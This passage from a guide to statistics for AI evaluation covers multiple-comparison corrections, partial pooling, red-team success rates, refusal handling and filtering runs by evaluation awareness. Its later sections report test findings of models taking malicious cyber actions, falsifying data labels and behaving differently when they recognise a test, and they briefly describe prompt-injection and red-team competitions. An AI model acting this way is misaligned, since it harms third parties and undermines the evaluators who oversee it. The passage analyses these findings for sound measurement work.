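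In *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, Mandujano Reyes (2026) simulated three levels of clustering and found that the correct standard errors for one model's score averaged about 1.4, 1.6 and 2.1 times the naive ones. Evan Miller, who adapted the standard formulas for AI evaluation in 2024, found ratios of up to 3 on real benchmarks. Clustering is a particular problem for subgroups, since a small one may draw on only a handful of passages. Repeated attempts at one task also form a cluster and can't be counted as separate tasks.

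### Correcting for several comparisons

A significant heterogeneity test doesn't show which subgroups differ. Evaluators who then compare particular subgroups need to correct for multiple comparisons, and which correction they choose depends on the kind of error they want to limit.

The Bonferroni correction divides the significance level by the number of tests. This keeps the chance of any false finding at or below 5%, however the tests are related. The Holm method in the multilingual benchmark's plan gives the same guarantee, and it always yields at least as many significant results as Bonferroni because its threshold loosens after each one. Bonferroni's remaining advantage is that it is easier to use, with a single threshold and simple confidence intervals.

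The Benjamini–Hochberg method limits the false discovery rate, the expected share of findings that are false. The evaluator ranks the *k* p-values from smallest to largest, finds the largest rank *i* at which the p-value is no more than *i* × 0.05/*k*, and accepts that result and every result with a smaller p-value. A result can therefore be accepted even if its p-value exceeds its own threshold, provided a larger p-value is within its threshold. The guarantee holds for independent tests and for some common kinds of positive dependence.

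Suppose an evaluator compares the performance of a model's safeguard in each of ten languages with its performance in English and gets p-values of 0.001, 0.004, 0.006, 0.012, 0.018, 0.04, 0.12, 0.30, 0.55 and 0.80.

| Method | Languages that pass | Error it limits |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 6 | False findings in each test taken alone |
| Bonferroni | 2 | The chance of any false finding |
| Holm | 3 | The chance of any false finding |
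| Benjamini–Hochberg | 5 | The expected share of findings that are false |

Holm is the better choice for a few confirmatory claims, where one false claim would mislead readers. Benjamini–Hochberg suits a search that produces a list of findings to retest. In a safety evaluation, where missing a failure is worse than raising a false alarm, a false discovery rate of 10% or 20% can be reasonable. But that rate applies to the list as a whole. If evaluators headline the language with the most alarming result, Benjamini–Hochberg does not limit the chance that this particular finding is false.

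Recent AI papers use both kinds of correction. *Towards Figurative Language Understanding in Moroccan Darija* (2026) used Benjamini–Hochberg to compare many pairs of models. Lee, Maurya and colleagues (2026), in *ROK-FORTRESS*, used Bonferroni for a set of interactions. They scored 14 models on harmful requests in English and Korean, with the details set in either the United States or Korea. Most models scored lower, meaning less harmful, in Korean. The researchers then tested whether the drop from English to Korean differed between the two settings.

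For three models, the 95% interval for this interaction excluded zero, with estimates of 7.7, 7.0 and 5.6 points. After correction for 14 tests, only the first two remained significant. The interaction was positive for 10 of the 14 models, but if positive and negative interactions were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would occur 18% of the time (sign test, p = 0.18). Lee and colleagues concluded that the interaction was specific to a few models. Both models that remained significant after correction are Korean, but the other two Korean models in the study showed no such effect, which weakens Korean origin as an explanation.

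Evaluators must also decide which tests a correction should count, because a correction can look strict while counting too few. *Surface Fairness, Deep Bias* (2025) tested four models on questions in 18 subjects while they played people of different sexes, ethnicities and migrant backgrounds. Of 720 comparisons between pairs of personas, five were significant before correction and two after. The researchers counted only the pairs within each group of personas because they did not plan to compare across groups. That is defensible for a claim about one group, but a reader who scans all 720 results for the most striking one needs a correction for all 720, with a significance threshold of 0.00007.

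### Two reanalyses of model rankings

Leaderboards involve many comparisons at once, and two 2026 reanalyses show how much the choice of method matters. Both compare models on overall scores, but the same methods apply to subgroups.

Chandrahas (2026), in *evalci*, a software library for comparing evaluation results, took the accuracy of nine models on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with 14,042 questions, from Meta's Llama 3 paper. Nine models make 36 pairs. After a Holm correction for all 36, three of the eight gaps between neighbours in the ranking were not significant:

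| Pair | Gap in points | Adjusted p-value |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo and Llama 3 8B | 1.3 | 0.065 |
| Llama 3 70B and Nemotron-4 340B | 1.0 | 0.065 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o | 0.8 | 0.065 |

The p-values match because the Holm correction makes each adjusted p-value at least as large as that of any higher-ranked result, so the first non-significant result sets a minimum for the rest.

These failures are much less certain than they look. Meta published only the overall scores, so Chandrahas had to build artificial question-by-question results to match them and use an unpaired test. On the published scores, a standard unpaired test gives the three gaps p-values of about 0.02 to 0.03 before correction. All three would pass Benjamini–Hochberg, because even the largest of the 36 p-values is below 0.05. They would probably pass Holm too if the evaluators could pair the questions, so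 Chandrahas describes three failures as an upper bound. The Llama 3 paper also does not make clear whether all the scores came from the same test procedure, and a difference in procedure could easily shift a score by a point.

Mandujano Reyes compared six small open models using their real question-by-question results on 1,497 questions in 14 subjects from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. Accuracy ranged from 23.8% to 29.1%. Five of the 15 pairs of models differed significantly before correction for multiple comparisons, and three did after either Bonferroni or Holm correction. Comparing the models question by question, rather than treating their scores as independent, reduced the standard error of a typical gap from about 1.6 points to 1.3. That is equivalent to adding about 60% more questions, but the number of pairs that were significant before correction stayed at five.

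Whether one of the three surviving gaps remains significant depends on the details of the analysis. A mixed model, which estimates model differences along with random variation between subjects and between questions, gave a p-value of 0.0034 for Mistral-7B-v0.1's lead over Yi-6B. That is just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0033 but below Holm's threshold for the third-smallest p-value, 0.05/13 = 0.0038. An evaluator who had not chosen the method in advance could report either result. An earlier version of the mixed model, which had terms for subjects but not for individual questions, lost the benefit of pairing, and its standard errors were about as large as in the unpaired analysis.

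The MMLU-Pro reanalysis does not show whether any model is better in some subjects than others, because the mixed model assumes that each lead is the same in every subject. To test this, evaluators would add a term for each combination of model and subject. With about 107 questions per subject on average, the standard error of a lead in one subject would be about 5 points, as in the physics and chemistry example. Evaluators would usually miss even a 10-point difference between the leads in two subjects.

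### Estimating a subgroup's result by partial pooling

A correction changes which differences count as findings, but it leaves the estimates alone. The largest of many subgroup differences is usually an overestimate, because chance helped to make it the largest. Partial pooling adjusts the estimate by combining the subgroup's own result with the overall result:

pooled estimate = overall + *w* × (observed − overall)
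*w* = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

Here τ is again the standard deviation of the true differences across subgroups, and SE is the standard error of the subgroup's observed difference. The weight *w* is close to 1 when a subgroup has plenty of data and close to 0 when it has little.

Suppose model A leads model B by 2 points overall, and its true lead varies between languages with a standard deviation of 3 points. In Bengali, where the benchmark has few questions, the observed lead is 15 points with a standard error of 10. The Bengali result gets a weight of 9/(9 + 100) = 0.083, so the pooled estimate is 2 + 0.083 × 13, or about 3 points. The adjustment is large because the observed lead is 13 points above the overall one. Sampling errors of that size, 1.3 standard errors, are common, but a true lead 13 points above the average would be more than four standard deviations from it.

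The 95% interval for the pooled estimate runs from about −3 to 9 points, compared with −5 to 35 for the Bengali data alone. With enough Bengali questions to reduce the standard error to 2 points, the weight on the Bengali data would be 0.69 and the pooled estimate would be 11 points.

When the ISIS-2 investigators trusted aspirin's overall effect over its subgroup results, they implicitly assumed a small τ. Evaluators who use the formula must state their assumption about τ as a number, which readers can then dispute.

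### HiBayES

Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *HiBayES*, built partial pooling into a software package at the UK AI Security Institute. It uses hierarchical models, which estimate results for questions, subjects and whole domains together. It is also Bayesian, so evaluators begin with a prior, a statement of which values they consider plausible, and the software updates it with the data. In the simplest version, the number of correct answers in domain *j* follows

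Correctⱼ ~ Binomial(*n*ⱼ, *p*ⱼ), with logit(*p*ⱼ) = domainⱼ and domainⱼ ~ Normal(μ, σ),

where the logit is the logarithm of the odds of a correct answer. The spread σ plays the role of τ, and the software estimates it from the prior and the data together.

In one example, Claude 3.5 Sonnet correctly answered 47% of 1,257 coding items and 84% of 6,768 reasoning items. A plain average over all the items is about 78%, because most of them test reasoning, while the HiBayES estimate of overall performance lies midway between the two domain scores. Both figures are valid, but they measure different things, and evaluators need to decide which one to pull the subgroup estimates towards.

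Luettgau and colleagues recommend the method for evaluations with fewer than 20 data points, where conventional tests are unreliable. But its estimates are stable partly because of the prior. In the coding and reasoning example, the prior for σ has a scale of 0.1 on the logit scale, or about 2.5 percentage points for a model near 50%. That example had thousands of items, so the data easily outweighed the prior. But if a model scored 50% overall and got 14 of 20 items right in one domain, holding σ at 0.1 would reduce that domain's estimate from 70% to about 51%. Cochrane warns of the same weakness in medical reviews, where a few small studies give poor estimates of the spread. Luettgau and colleagues advise evaluators to simulate data from the prior and check whether the results are plausible. Evaluators with little data should also show how the estimates change under a wider prior.

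The paper also makes the stronger claim that a hierarchical model needs no correction for multiplicity, because it estimates everything at once. This is partly right, because if the subgroups do not really differ, the estimated spread will usually be small and the model will pull extreme results towards the average. But this protection depends on a reasonable prior and covers only the comparisons inside the model. An evaluator who tries several ways of dividing the items and reports the most interesting one still has the problem that Gelman and Loken described. The method also does not guarantee that the chance of at least one false finding stays within 5%, so a confirmatory claim that needs that limit still needs a correction.

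The paper's rule for comparing results is weaker. Under that rule, two models differ if their 95% intervals do not overlap, the result is inconclusive if they partly overlap, and the models are equivalent if one interval lies inside the other. The rule misses real differences for the reason given earlier about overlapping intervals, and it makes equivalence easier to claim when samples are small. If one model's interval is 78% to 82% and another, tested on a few tasks, has an interval of 50% to 95%, the two would count as equivalent, although the second could be 30 points worse. A better approach is to calculate an interval for the difference itself and claim equivalence only if every value in that interval is too small to matter.

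Luettgau and colleagues still made the most common error in their analysis of GAIA, a benchmark for AI agents, even though they modeled the data well. They ran AI models on 165 tasks, usually ten times each, and found that most tasks had success rates near 0% or 100%. Their beta-binomial model suited this pattern because it gives each task its own success probability. They then concluded that more reasoning effort helped OpenAI's o1 model on easy and medium tasks but not on hard ones, because the interval for the effect excluded zero for easy and medium tasks and included it for hard ones. This again treats a significant effect in one group and a nonsignificant effect in another as evidence that the effects differ. Their software could have estimated the difference between the effects directly.

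### Hard questions and weak models

In NIST AI 800-3, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) applied a related method to 22 AI models on three benchmarks. They used generalised linear mixed models, which estimate each AI model's ability and each question's difficulty together. They call an AI model's score on the fixed questions "benchmark accuracy" and its score on all similar questions "generalised accuracy". The two have different standard errors.

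Suppose a subject has *n* questions and the model answers each one *r* times. Let *B* be the variance between questions in the model's true success rate, and *W* the average variance between repeated answers to the same question. Then

SE of benchmark accuracy = √(*W* / *nr*)
SE of generalised accuracy = √(*B*/*n* + *W*/*nr*).

For 50 questions, an 80% success rate, *B* = 0.10 and *W* = 0.06, the results are as follows.

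| Runs per question | SE of benchmark accuracy | SE of generalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 points | 5.7 points |
| 10 | 1.1 points | 4.6 points |

Running the model more times on the same 50 questions quickly gives a precise estimate of its accuracy on those questions (benchmark accuracy), but adds little information about its accuracy in the subject as a whole (generalised accuracy), which takes more questions to estimate. NIST notes that two models can therefore differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalised accuracy. A developer can use benchmark accuracy to check whether an update broke anything on a fixed set of questions, but needs generalised accuracy to claim that a model is weak at chemistry.

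The relative sizes of *B* and *W* also vary by task. On two reasoning tasks where a set of models averaged about 83%, Keller and colleagues found that answers to word problems about tables were consistent from run to run but varied more between questions. The same models were less consistent on each question when judging whether arguments were valid. Extra runs would therefore help more on the argument task, while the table task would benefit more from extra questions.

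On GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, the estimated difficulties were higher for chemistry than for physics or biology across the 22 models. This is a level difference, and it is not evidence that any one model is weak in chemistry. Some of those models could be unusually good at chemistry and still score lower there than in physics. To find a weakness specific to one model, evaluators can add a term for the combination of model and subject:

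logit(*p*) = ability of the model − difficulty of the question + interaction of model and subject

Partial pooling of the interaction terms then keeps a few unlucky questions from making a model look weak.

The models' shared lower scores in chemistry could mean that the benchmark's chemistry questions are harder or that current language models are all worse at chemistry than at physics. Evaluators cannot tell which from the 22 models' scores alone, because either would lower every model's chemistry score. They would need an independent measure of difficulty, such as the scores of human chemists and physicists. The question writers' difficulty ratings might have served, but they were only weakly related to the questions' difficulty for the models.

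### When one subgroup really is exceptional

Partial pooling pulls extreme results toward the average because they are probably flukes. This improves estimates on average, but it can badly distort the estimate for a subgroup that really is exceptional. Suppose a safeguard's true attack success rate is about 3% in 19 languages, and 20 of 40 attacks in Zulu succeed. If evaluators assume that true rates vary across languages with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points, the observed Zulu rate of 50%, with a standard error of 7.9 points, gets a weight of 0.06, and the pooled estimate is about 6%. But if the true rate were 6%, 20 successes in 40 independent attacks would be almost impossible. Evaluators can catch this error by simulating new data from the fitted model and checking whether results like the observed ones appear.

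Estimating the spread from all 20 languages only partly solves the problem. Zulu alone would raise the estimated spread to about 10 points, and the pooled estimate for Zulu would rise to about 34%, still far below the observed rate. The model would also hardly pool the other languages, because one outlier had made all of them look highly variable.

The cause is the assumption that true subgroup results follow a normal distribution, in which extreme values are very rare. Cochrane acknowledges that such assumptions are hard to check. A distribution with heavier tails, such as Student's t, allows for an occasional exceptional subgroup and pulls its estimate towards the average much less. Evaluators can also pool similar subgroups, for example by pulling the estimate for Zulu towards those for other languages with little training text rather than towards the one for English.

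Partial pooling pulls results furthest towards the average in subgroups with few test items. In AI evaluations, these often include languages with little training text, where a model is most likely to be weak, so pooling can hide real weaknesses. Evaluators should therefore print the raw counts beside every pooled estimate. Pooling doesn't change the fact that 20 attacks in Zulu succeeded, so in a safety evaluation they should also retest any subgroup where pooling turns an alarming result into a reassuring one.

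## Red-team successes and filtered runs

The testers behind the Zulu result recorded all 40 attempts as well as the 20 that worked, so a success rate can be calculated. Many red-team findings don't include the number of attempts. Testers search for failures, drop approaches that don't work and write up those that do, so every success they report is a post hoc finding, even if the exercise followed a written plan. Evaluators create a similar problem when they discard runs because of what the model did in them, such as refusing to answer.

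*TACET* (Abuah, 2026) presents a programming language for checking statistical claims. The paper compares two drug trials with the same p-value. One reports on patients over 65, whom the investigators could have listed before treating anybody. The other reports on patients who responded to treatment, a group that could be identified only once the results were in. The language permanently bars a sample chosen by its outcome from being used for confirmatory claims, whatever the analyst intended.

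### What a success can show

One reproducible case is enough to show that a failure is possible, however many attempts came before it, so no correction for multiplicity is needed. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) calls this use of red-teaming an "existence proof" and largely exempts it from its criticism of attack success rates. The case has to be reproducible because models often answer the same prompt differently. When more than 80 testers from 14 countries tried to extract protected data from AI applications, identical prompts leaked the data only some of the time, according to the *Challenge Report* (2026) from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA). Testers should therefore rerun a successful case and report how often it recurs, such as 3 times in 20 reruns.

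Showing that a model can be made to fail rarely distinguishes it from other models. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a competition in which almost 2,000 participants made about 1.8 million attempts to make 22 models misbehave, and more than 62,000 succeeded. Every model failed repeatedly, and on every type of forbidden behaviour.

Reporting how often a behavior happens requires a defined set of attempts, including what the testers ask for, how many tries they get and what counts as success. Small changes in the definition can produce very different rates, each correct for its own definition. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave the model difficult cybersecurity challenges in a simulated environment. The model took malicious actions against outside targets in 60 of 499 runs (12%) when the instructions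 didn't mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 (0.4%) when they ruled it out more explicitly.

The number of tries can matter even more. Chouldechova and colleagues examined a published comparison in which two attack methods had success rates of 89% and 31%. The first method was scored on the best of 392 responses to each request, and the second on a single response. If a request has a 1% chance of succeeding on each try, the chance of at least one success in 392 independent tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or 98%. The comparison is therefore weak evidence of which method works better.

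A claim that a model is weaker in one category than in others is supported only if testers of similar skill made the same number of attempts in each category and the requests were comparably harmful. In another study that Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed, two OpenAI models failed most often on requests about political activities. Answering would clearly have broken OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten requests in that category. Seven were borderline and two were plainly harmless, so the models may have been answering questions they were allowed to answer.

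Whoever judges the responses must also be equally accurate in each category. If α is the true success rate, the expected measured rate is

measured rate = (share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of failures it wrongly counts as successes) × (1 − α).

Suppose the true attack success rate is 3% in both English and Yoruba, and an automated judge catches 90% of real successes in each. If it wrongly flags 1% of harmless English responses and 7% of harmless Yoruba ones, the measured rates will be about 3.7% and 9.5%. More attempts would only make this false difference look more certain.

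Translating one set of prompts into every language equalises much of the effort across them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a joint exercise in which national AI institutes did this, testing two models on five categories of harm in ten languages. According to *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), the institutes used more than 6,000 translated prompts, and human annotators checked the scores that an AI model had assigned.

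### The worst of fifty categories

Equal effort still leaves chance. Suppose testers make 20 attempts in each of 50 request categories, and the true success rate is 5% everywhere. The number of successes in a category follows a binomial distribution, which gives these expected results:

| Successes in 20 attempts | Attack success rate | Expected number of categories |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 17.9 |
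| 1 | 5% | 18.9 |
| 2 | 10% | 9.4 |
| 3 | 15% | 3.0 |
| 4 or more | 20% or more | 0.8 |

Each category has a 1.6% chance of showing a failure rate of 20% or more, so the chance that at least one of the 50 does is 1 − 0.984^50, or about 55%. A report on this safeguard would probably list a category with four times the average failure rate and about 18 others with no failures, even though the safeguard is equally strong in all 50.

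If the testers then make 20 new attempts in the worst category, they should expect one success, because the true rate there is still 5%. The drop from 20% to about 5% is regression to the mean. The testers picked the category for its high success rate, which was partly luck, and that luck doesn't carry over to new attempts. A developer who patches the safeguard between the two tests will see this drop even if the patch does nothing. To measure the patch's effect, testers need to run the old safeguard again alongside the new one.

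The worst category's rate also tends to fall on a retest when the categories really differ. If true rates vary around 5% with a standard deviation of 3 points, the partial pooling formula gives a category with 4 successes in 20 a weight of about 0.28. Its expected retest rate is 5 + 0.28 × 15, or about 9%, which is still a real weakness but less than half the 20% first observed.

A Bonferroni correction for 50 categories would require six successes in 20 attempts to conclude that a category's true success rate is above 5%. A category with a true rate of 20% would reach six only about one time in five, so testers who rely on the correction alone will miss most weaknesses of that size. Retesting the few worst categories finds more of these weaknesses.

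Benchmarks built from successful attacks involve the same selection. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a set of 2,679 attacks, all of which had succeeded in a public competition. The set includes up to nine attacks for each pairing of a model with a forbidden behaviour, and some pairings had none. Such a set is useful for checking whether known weaknesses persist, but it can't show how often attacks succeed in general. It can also exaggerate newer models' advantage over older ones. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on attacks that automated attackers had designed to beat earlier GPT models, and acknowledges in the system card that the earlier models' lower scores were therefore expected. OpenAI also used attackers that weren't involved in the model's training, which gives better evidence of a general improvement.

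### Results by category and language

IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025) gives unusually full counts. In late 2024, 54 experts from nine countries looked for cultural bias in four models, working in English and in a regional language. They flagged 2,209 responses as biased, and annotators confirmed 1,335. Adding the English and regional counts gives these totals:

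| Type of bias | Flagged | Confirmed | Share of all flagged | Share of all confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender | 570 | 348 | 25.8% | 26.1% |
| Race, religion or ethnicity | 505 | 305 | 22.9% | 22.8% |
| Geography or national identity | 510 | 302 | 23.1% | 22.6% |
| Socio-economic | 426 | 253 | 19.3% | 19.0% |
| Other | 198 | 127 | 9.0% | 9.5% |

IMDA reported that gender bias had the largest share of successes and suggested that the breakdown could help developers decide where to strengthen safeguards. But each bias category's share of confirmed responses almost exactly matches its share of flagged ones, so gender came first because testers flagged more responses about it. This may be because the models were weaker there or because testers tried more often to elicit gender bias, and the counts don't show which.

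The confirmation rates don't identify a weak category either. Race, religion or ethnicity had the highest rate in English (55.6%) but the lowest in the regional languages (63.8%). If the responses are independent, a heterogeneity test across the five categories gives p = 0.29 in English and p = 0.06 in the regional languages. These rates also measure how often annotators agreed with the testers, because the denominator includes only responses that a tester flagged.

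Annotators confirmed 49.2% of flagged responses in English and 67.2% in the regional languages. This 18-point gap is more than eight standard errors from zero, too large to plausibly be due to chance. It could plausibly be due to differences between graders, since IMDA-affiliated staff judged the English responses and annotators fluent in each regional language judged the rest. IMDA describes the results as indicative and lists several confounding factors.

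For its 2026 exercise, IMDA gave testers the same seven tasks in English and in their regional language and calculated success rates per attempt, which makes the comparison much fairer. Regional-language rates were 1 to 31 points higher for three of the four groups of techniques and 11 points lower for the fourth. The tables don't show how many attempts each rate is based on, so readers can't calculate the standard errors.

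Per-attempt rates can still mislead if the categories being compared contain different mixes of attempts. In the 2025 agent competition, the average success rate was 17.1% for breaches of confidentiality and 7.0% for tasks with conflicting objectives. The confidentiality figure combines direct attempts, which came from the user, with indirect ones, which came through outside material that the agent read. The conflicting-objectives category had only direct attempts. On direct attempts alone, the rates were 7.8% and 7.0%, so most of the difference came from including indirect attempts in the confidentiality figure.

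### When no attack succeeds

A category with no successes can still have a substantial failure rate. If the true rate is *p*, the chance of seeing no successes in *n* independent attempts is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The upper 95% bound is the value of *p* at which that chance falls to 5%:

(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*.

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 20, which is 2.996. With 20 attempts the exact bound is 14%, so there is no evidence that any of the 18 perfect categories in the earlier example is safer than the 5% average. With 300 attempts the bound is 1%. Even that may not be reassuring, because an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts at a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

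*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) sent the same 75 harmful requests to Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, in six languages. An automated judge labelled none of the English responses unsafe, which is consistent with a true rate of up to about 4%. It labelled between 5 and 8 responses unsafe in each of the other five languages. Since English had none, each of these is a disagreement with English on the same request. If the two languages were equally safe, the probability that all *k* disagreements would fall on the same side is 2 × 0.5^*k*, which is 0.008 for the 8 in Swahili or Bengali and 0.06 for the 5 in Tagalog. After a Holm correction for five languages, the difference from English is still statistically significant for Swahili and Bengali, but not for Tagalog.

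Narrower breakdowns of the same data are much weaker evidence. The paper's 24% rate for one subset of the Yoruba requests comes from six of 25 responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked the labels. Newer models also may not have the same gap. *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026) gave GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 perfect safety scores both on 670 English prompts and on 2,680 prompts in four languages, including English. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 0.65 in English and 0.53 across all four languages, so its score in the other three was about 0.49.

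The 3/*n* bound is too low when attempts are clustered. If 300 attempts consist of ten rewordings of each of 30 ideas, and the rewordings of an idea succeed or fail together, the bound is closer to 3/30, or 10%.

The attempts must also represent the situations that the claim covers, which is harder to check. The evaluation company Apollo Research tested whether GPT-6 Astra would falsify data labels in a simulated research task. The model did so in 17 of 10,000 ordinary runs, and in none of 20,000 runs whose prompts explained the harm that inaccurate data would cause. The second result gives an upper bound of 0.015%, which applies only to that task with that explanation. Across Apollo's tests, the model mentioned being evaluated in 41% to 51% of samples, depending on the reasoning setting. Apollo concluded that the low rates were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment.

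### Dropping refusals

Evaluators sometimes calculate accuracy only on the questions a model answered. Suppose a benchmark has 50 easy questions and 50 hard ones, and two models can each solve 90% of the easy questions and 30% of the hard ones. Model A answers everything, while model B refuses 30 of the hard questions.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy items solved | 45 of 50 | 45 of 50 |
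| Hard items solved | 15 of 50 | 6 of 20 |
| Refused | 0 | 30 |
| Accuracy on answered items | 60% | 73% |
| Accuracy with refusals counted as wrong | 60% | 51% |

Model B looks 13 points better or 9 points worse, although the two models are equally capable. Its refusals removed mostly low-scoring items from its own test. Setting the rule in advance doesn't remove the bias, because the bias comes from the selection, not from the analyst's freedom to choose.

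Splitting the results by difficulty reveals the problem here, since both models score 90% on easy items and 30% on hard ones. But this works only if model B's refusals of hard items are unrelated to whether it could have solved them. If it refused only items it would have got wrong, it would solve 15 of the remaining 20 hard items and score 75%.

Evaluators should therefore report the number of refusals in each subgroup, and accuracy both on answered items and on all items. They can also report the range of scores possible if the model had answered every item. For Model B, which solved 51 items and refused 30, that score could be anywhere from 51% to 81%. Comparing the models only on items that both answered is fair to both, but it doesn't measure performance on the rest. The choice of headline figure depends on the evaluation's purpose. A refusal is a failure for a chemist who needs an answer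 and a success for a safeguard, while in a test of dangerous capabilities it leaves the capability unmeasured.

Wang, Tyrin and Boiko (2026) give two scores for this reason in *onepot-Bench 0*. They put 800 chemistry questions to Claude Fable 5 at three levels of reasoning effort. Most of its refusals were on the 160 questions about biologics, which are medicines made from large biological molecules. One score counts refusals as wrong. For the other, they passed the refused questions to a second model, Claude Opus 5.

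| Reasoning effort | Refusals, all questions | Biologics, refusals counted as wrong | Biologics, refusals passed to Opus 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 38 | 66% | 86% |
| Medium | 60 | 62% | 90% |
| High | 75 | 60% | 95% |

More reasoning appears to make Fable 5 slightly worse at biologics when refusals count as wrong, but the trend reverses when refused questions are rerouted to Opus 5. At high effort, Fable 5 scored at least 92% in every other group of questions, so a reader who saw only its 60% on biologics might conclude that it knew little about the subject. However, the 95% score with rerouting measures the two models together, and Opus 5 alone scored 96%. How well Fable 5 would have done on the questions it refused is unknown.

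A few refusals have little effect on a score. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) notes that one comparison model refused 1.7% of 408 chemistry questions, so the rule for counting refusals could move its score of 73.3% by no more than 1.7 points, which is within the reported margin of 4.3. Readers can't check this when a report omits refusals. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* covers DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions with both harmless and dangerous uses. Scale AI developed it with CAISSI, the AI evaluation centre at NIST. The article gives an accuracy of about 50% for most models and 67% for the best, but not how refusals were counted.

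Broken answers can bias a comparison in the same way. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) reports attack success rates by language as percentages of the responses its researchers could score. The 70-billion-parameter Apertus model got stuck in loops on most Amharic prompts, and the paper warns that the responses left were few and not a random sample. The model's attack success rate was 9.0% in Amharic and 20.6% in Bulgarian, but this difference may not mean that the model is safer in Amharic.

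### Dropping runs that mention a test

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and that reasoning sometimes mentions that they might be in a test. Evaluators who worry that a model behaves better when it expects to be judged may keep only the runs without such a mention.

Removing trials in which the model mentions a test also changes the mix of scenarios. Suppose evaluators run 500 trials of a crude scenario, in which the model misbehaves 2% of the time, and 500 of a subtle one, in which it misbehaves 10% of the time. The overall rate is 6%. If the model mentions a test in 80% of the crude trials and 20% of the subtle ones, the filter leaves 100 crude and 400 subtle trials, and the rate rises to 8.4%. Awareness has no effect on behaviour in this example, so the rise comes entirely from the changed mix,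 but it could be mistaken for evidence that awareness had been suppressing misbehaviour. Reporting each scenario separately would avoid this mistake.

Mentions of testing also correlate with the behaviour that evaluators want to measure. According to the studies reviewed in *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026), runs with such mentions tend to have more refusals and higher safety scores, so dropping them also drops many refusals. A single filter can also group together very different runs. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* found that Qwen3-32B's compliance rate was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when its reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its safety.

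A model may recognise that it is being tested without saying so during the run. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites results from the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards whether the interaction had been a test, version 4.5 identified 12.5% of the tests and version 4.6 identified 45.5%, but the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%. A filter that removed runs with such mentions would therefore have removed fewer from version 4.6, even though it was better at recognising tests.

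OpenAI published results with and without such a filter for GPT-6 Astra. Its researchers took 54,218 coding tasks from the company's records, had Astra and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol each continue them in simulation, and used an automated monitor to flag serious misbehaviour. Astra received 34 flags, 53% fewer than Sol's 73. Astra's reasoning showed evaluation awareness in 9.6% of tasks, compared with 2.8% for Sol. On the tasks where neither model showed it, Astra had about 57% fewer flags than Sol.

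The difference between 53% and 57% means little, because counts of 34 and 73 are compatible with a true reduction of anywhere from about 30% to 70%, if the flags are independent. The similar results suggest that voiced awareness doesn't explain Astra's advantage. For it to explain the whole gap of 39 flags, Astra would have to have suppressed serious misbehaviour in 0.75% of the roughly 5,200 tasks where it voiced awareness, which is more than five times Sol's overall rate. None of this rules out unvoiced awareness, which could affect any of the 54,218 tasks.

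Anthropic responded to the same problem by withholding results. Willison (2025) quotes its system card for Claude Haiku 4.5, which reports that the model's outputs often mentioned testing in all three scenarios of a suite about extreme misconduct. Because the suite consisted of variations on those scenarios, Anthropic expected unspoken awareness of testing throughout and didn't trust the results to represent real behaviour. That is a good reason not to rely on them, but publishing the counts with the warning would have let readers judge for themselves.

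Editing the model's reasoning is a more direct test of the effect of awareness than filtering. In experiments described in the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed reasoning about being tested from some runs and decreased when they inserted it into others. Because the researchers changed the reasoning themselves, a different mix of scenarios can't explain the result. The method can still miss awareness that never appears in the text. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) calls the wider evidence on behaviour mixed. It cites a study in which training on documents about how evaluations work made models score as safer without any mention of a test.

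## Subgroups of people in trials of AI assistance

A red-team exercise can generate thousands of attempts cheaply, but an uplift study needs people, who cost far more and differ in more ways. Participants vary in their skill at the task, their experience with AI and the kind of work they do, and any of these could plausibly make AI more useful to some people than to others. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) notes that earlier studies tended to find larger benefits for less experienced workers. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports a trial of 96 Google engineers in which those who spent more hours a day on coding were faster with AI, which hints at something closer to the reverse.

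Few uplift studies are large enough to settle such questions. For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance*, Paskov, Wei and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners about 16 studies. The median study had 110 participants. With a pass-or-fail outcome and a success rate near 50%, a trial of that size has an 80% chance of detecting an overall gain of 27 percentage points. A difference in gain between two equal halves of the sample would have to be 53 points for the trial to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

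Some subgroup comparisons fail because the groups did different tasks. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026), 10 people without a science or engineering background answered written and multiple-choice questions, while 47 people with such a background did coding and agentic tasks. Any difference in uplift between the groups could therefore come from the tasks rather than the people.

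### METR's trial of experienced developers

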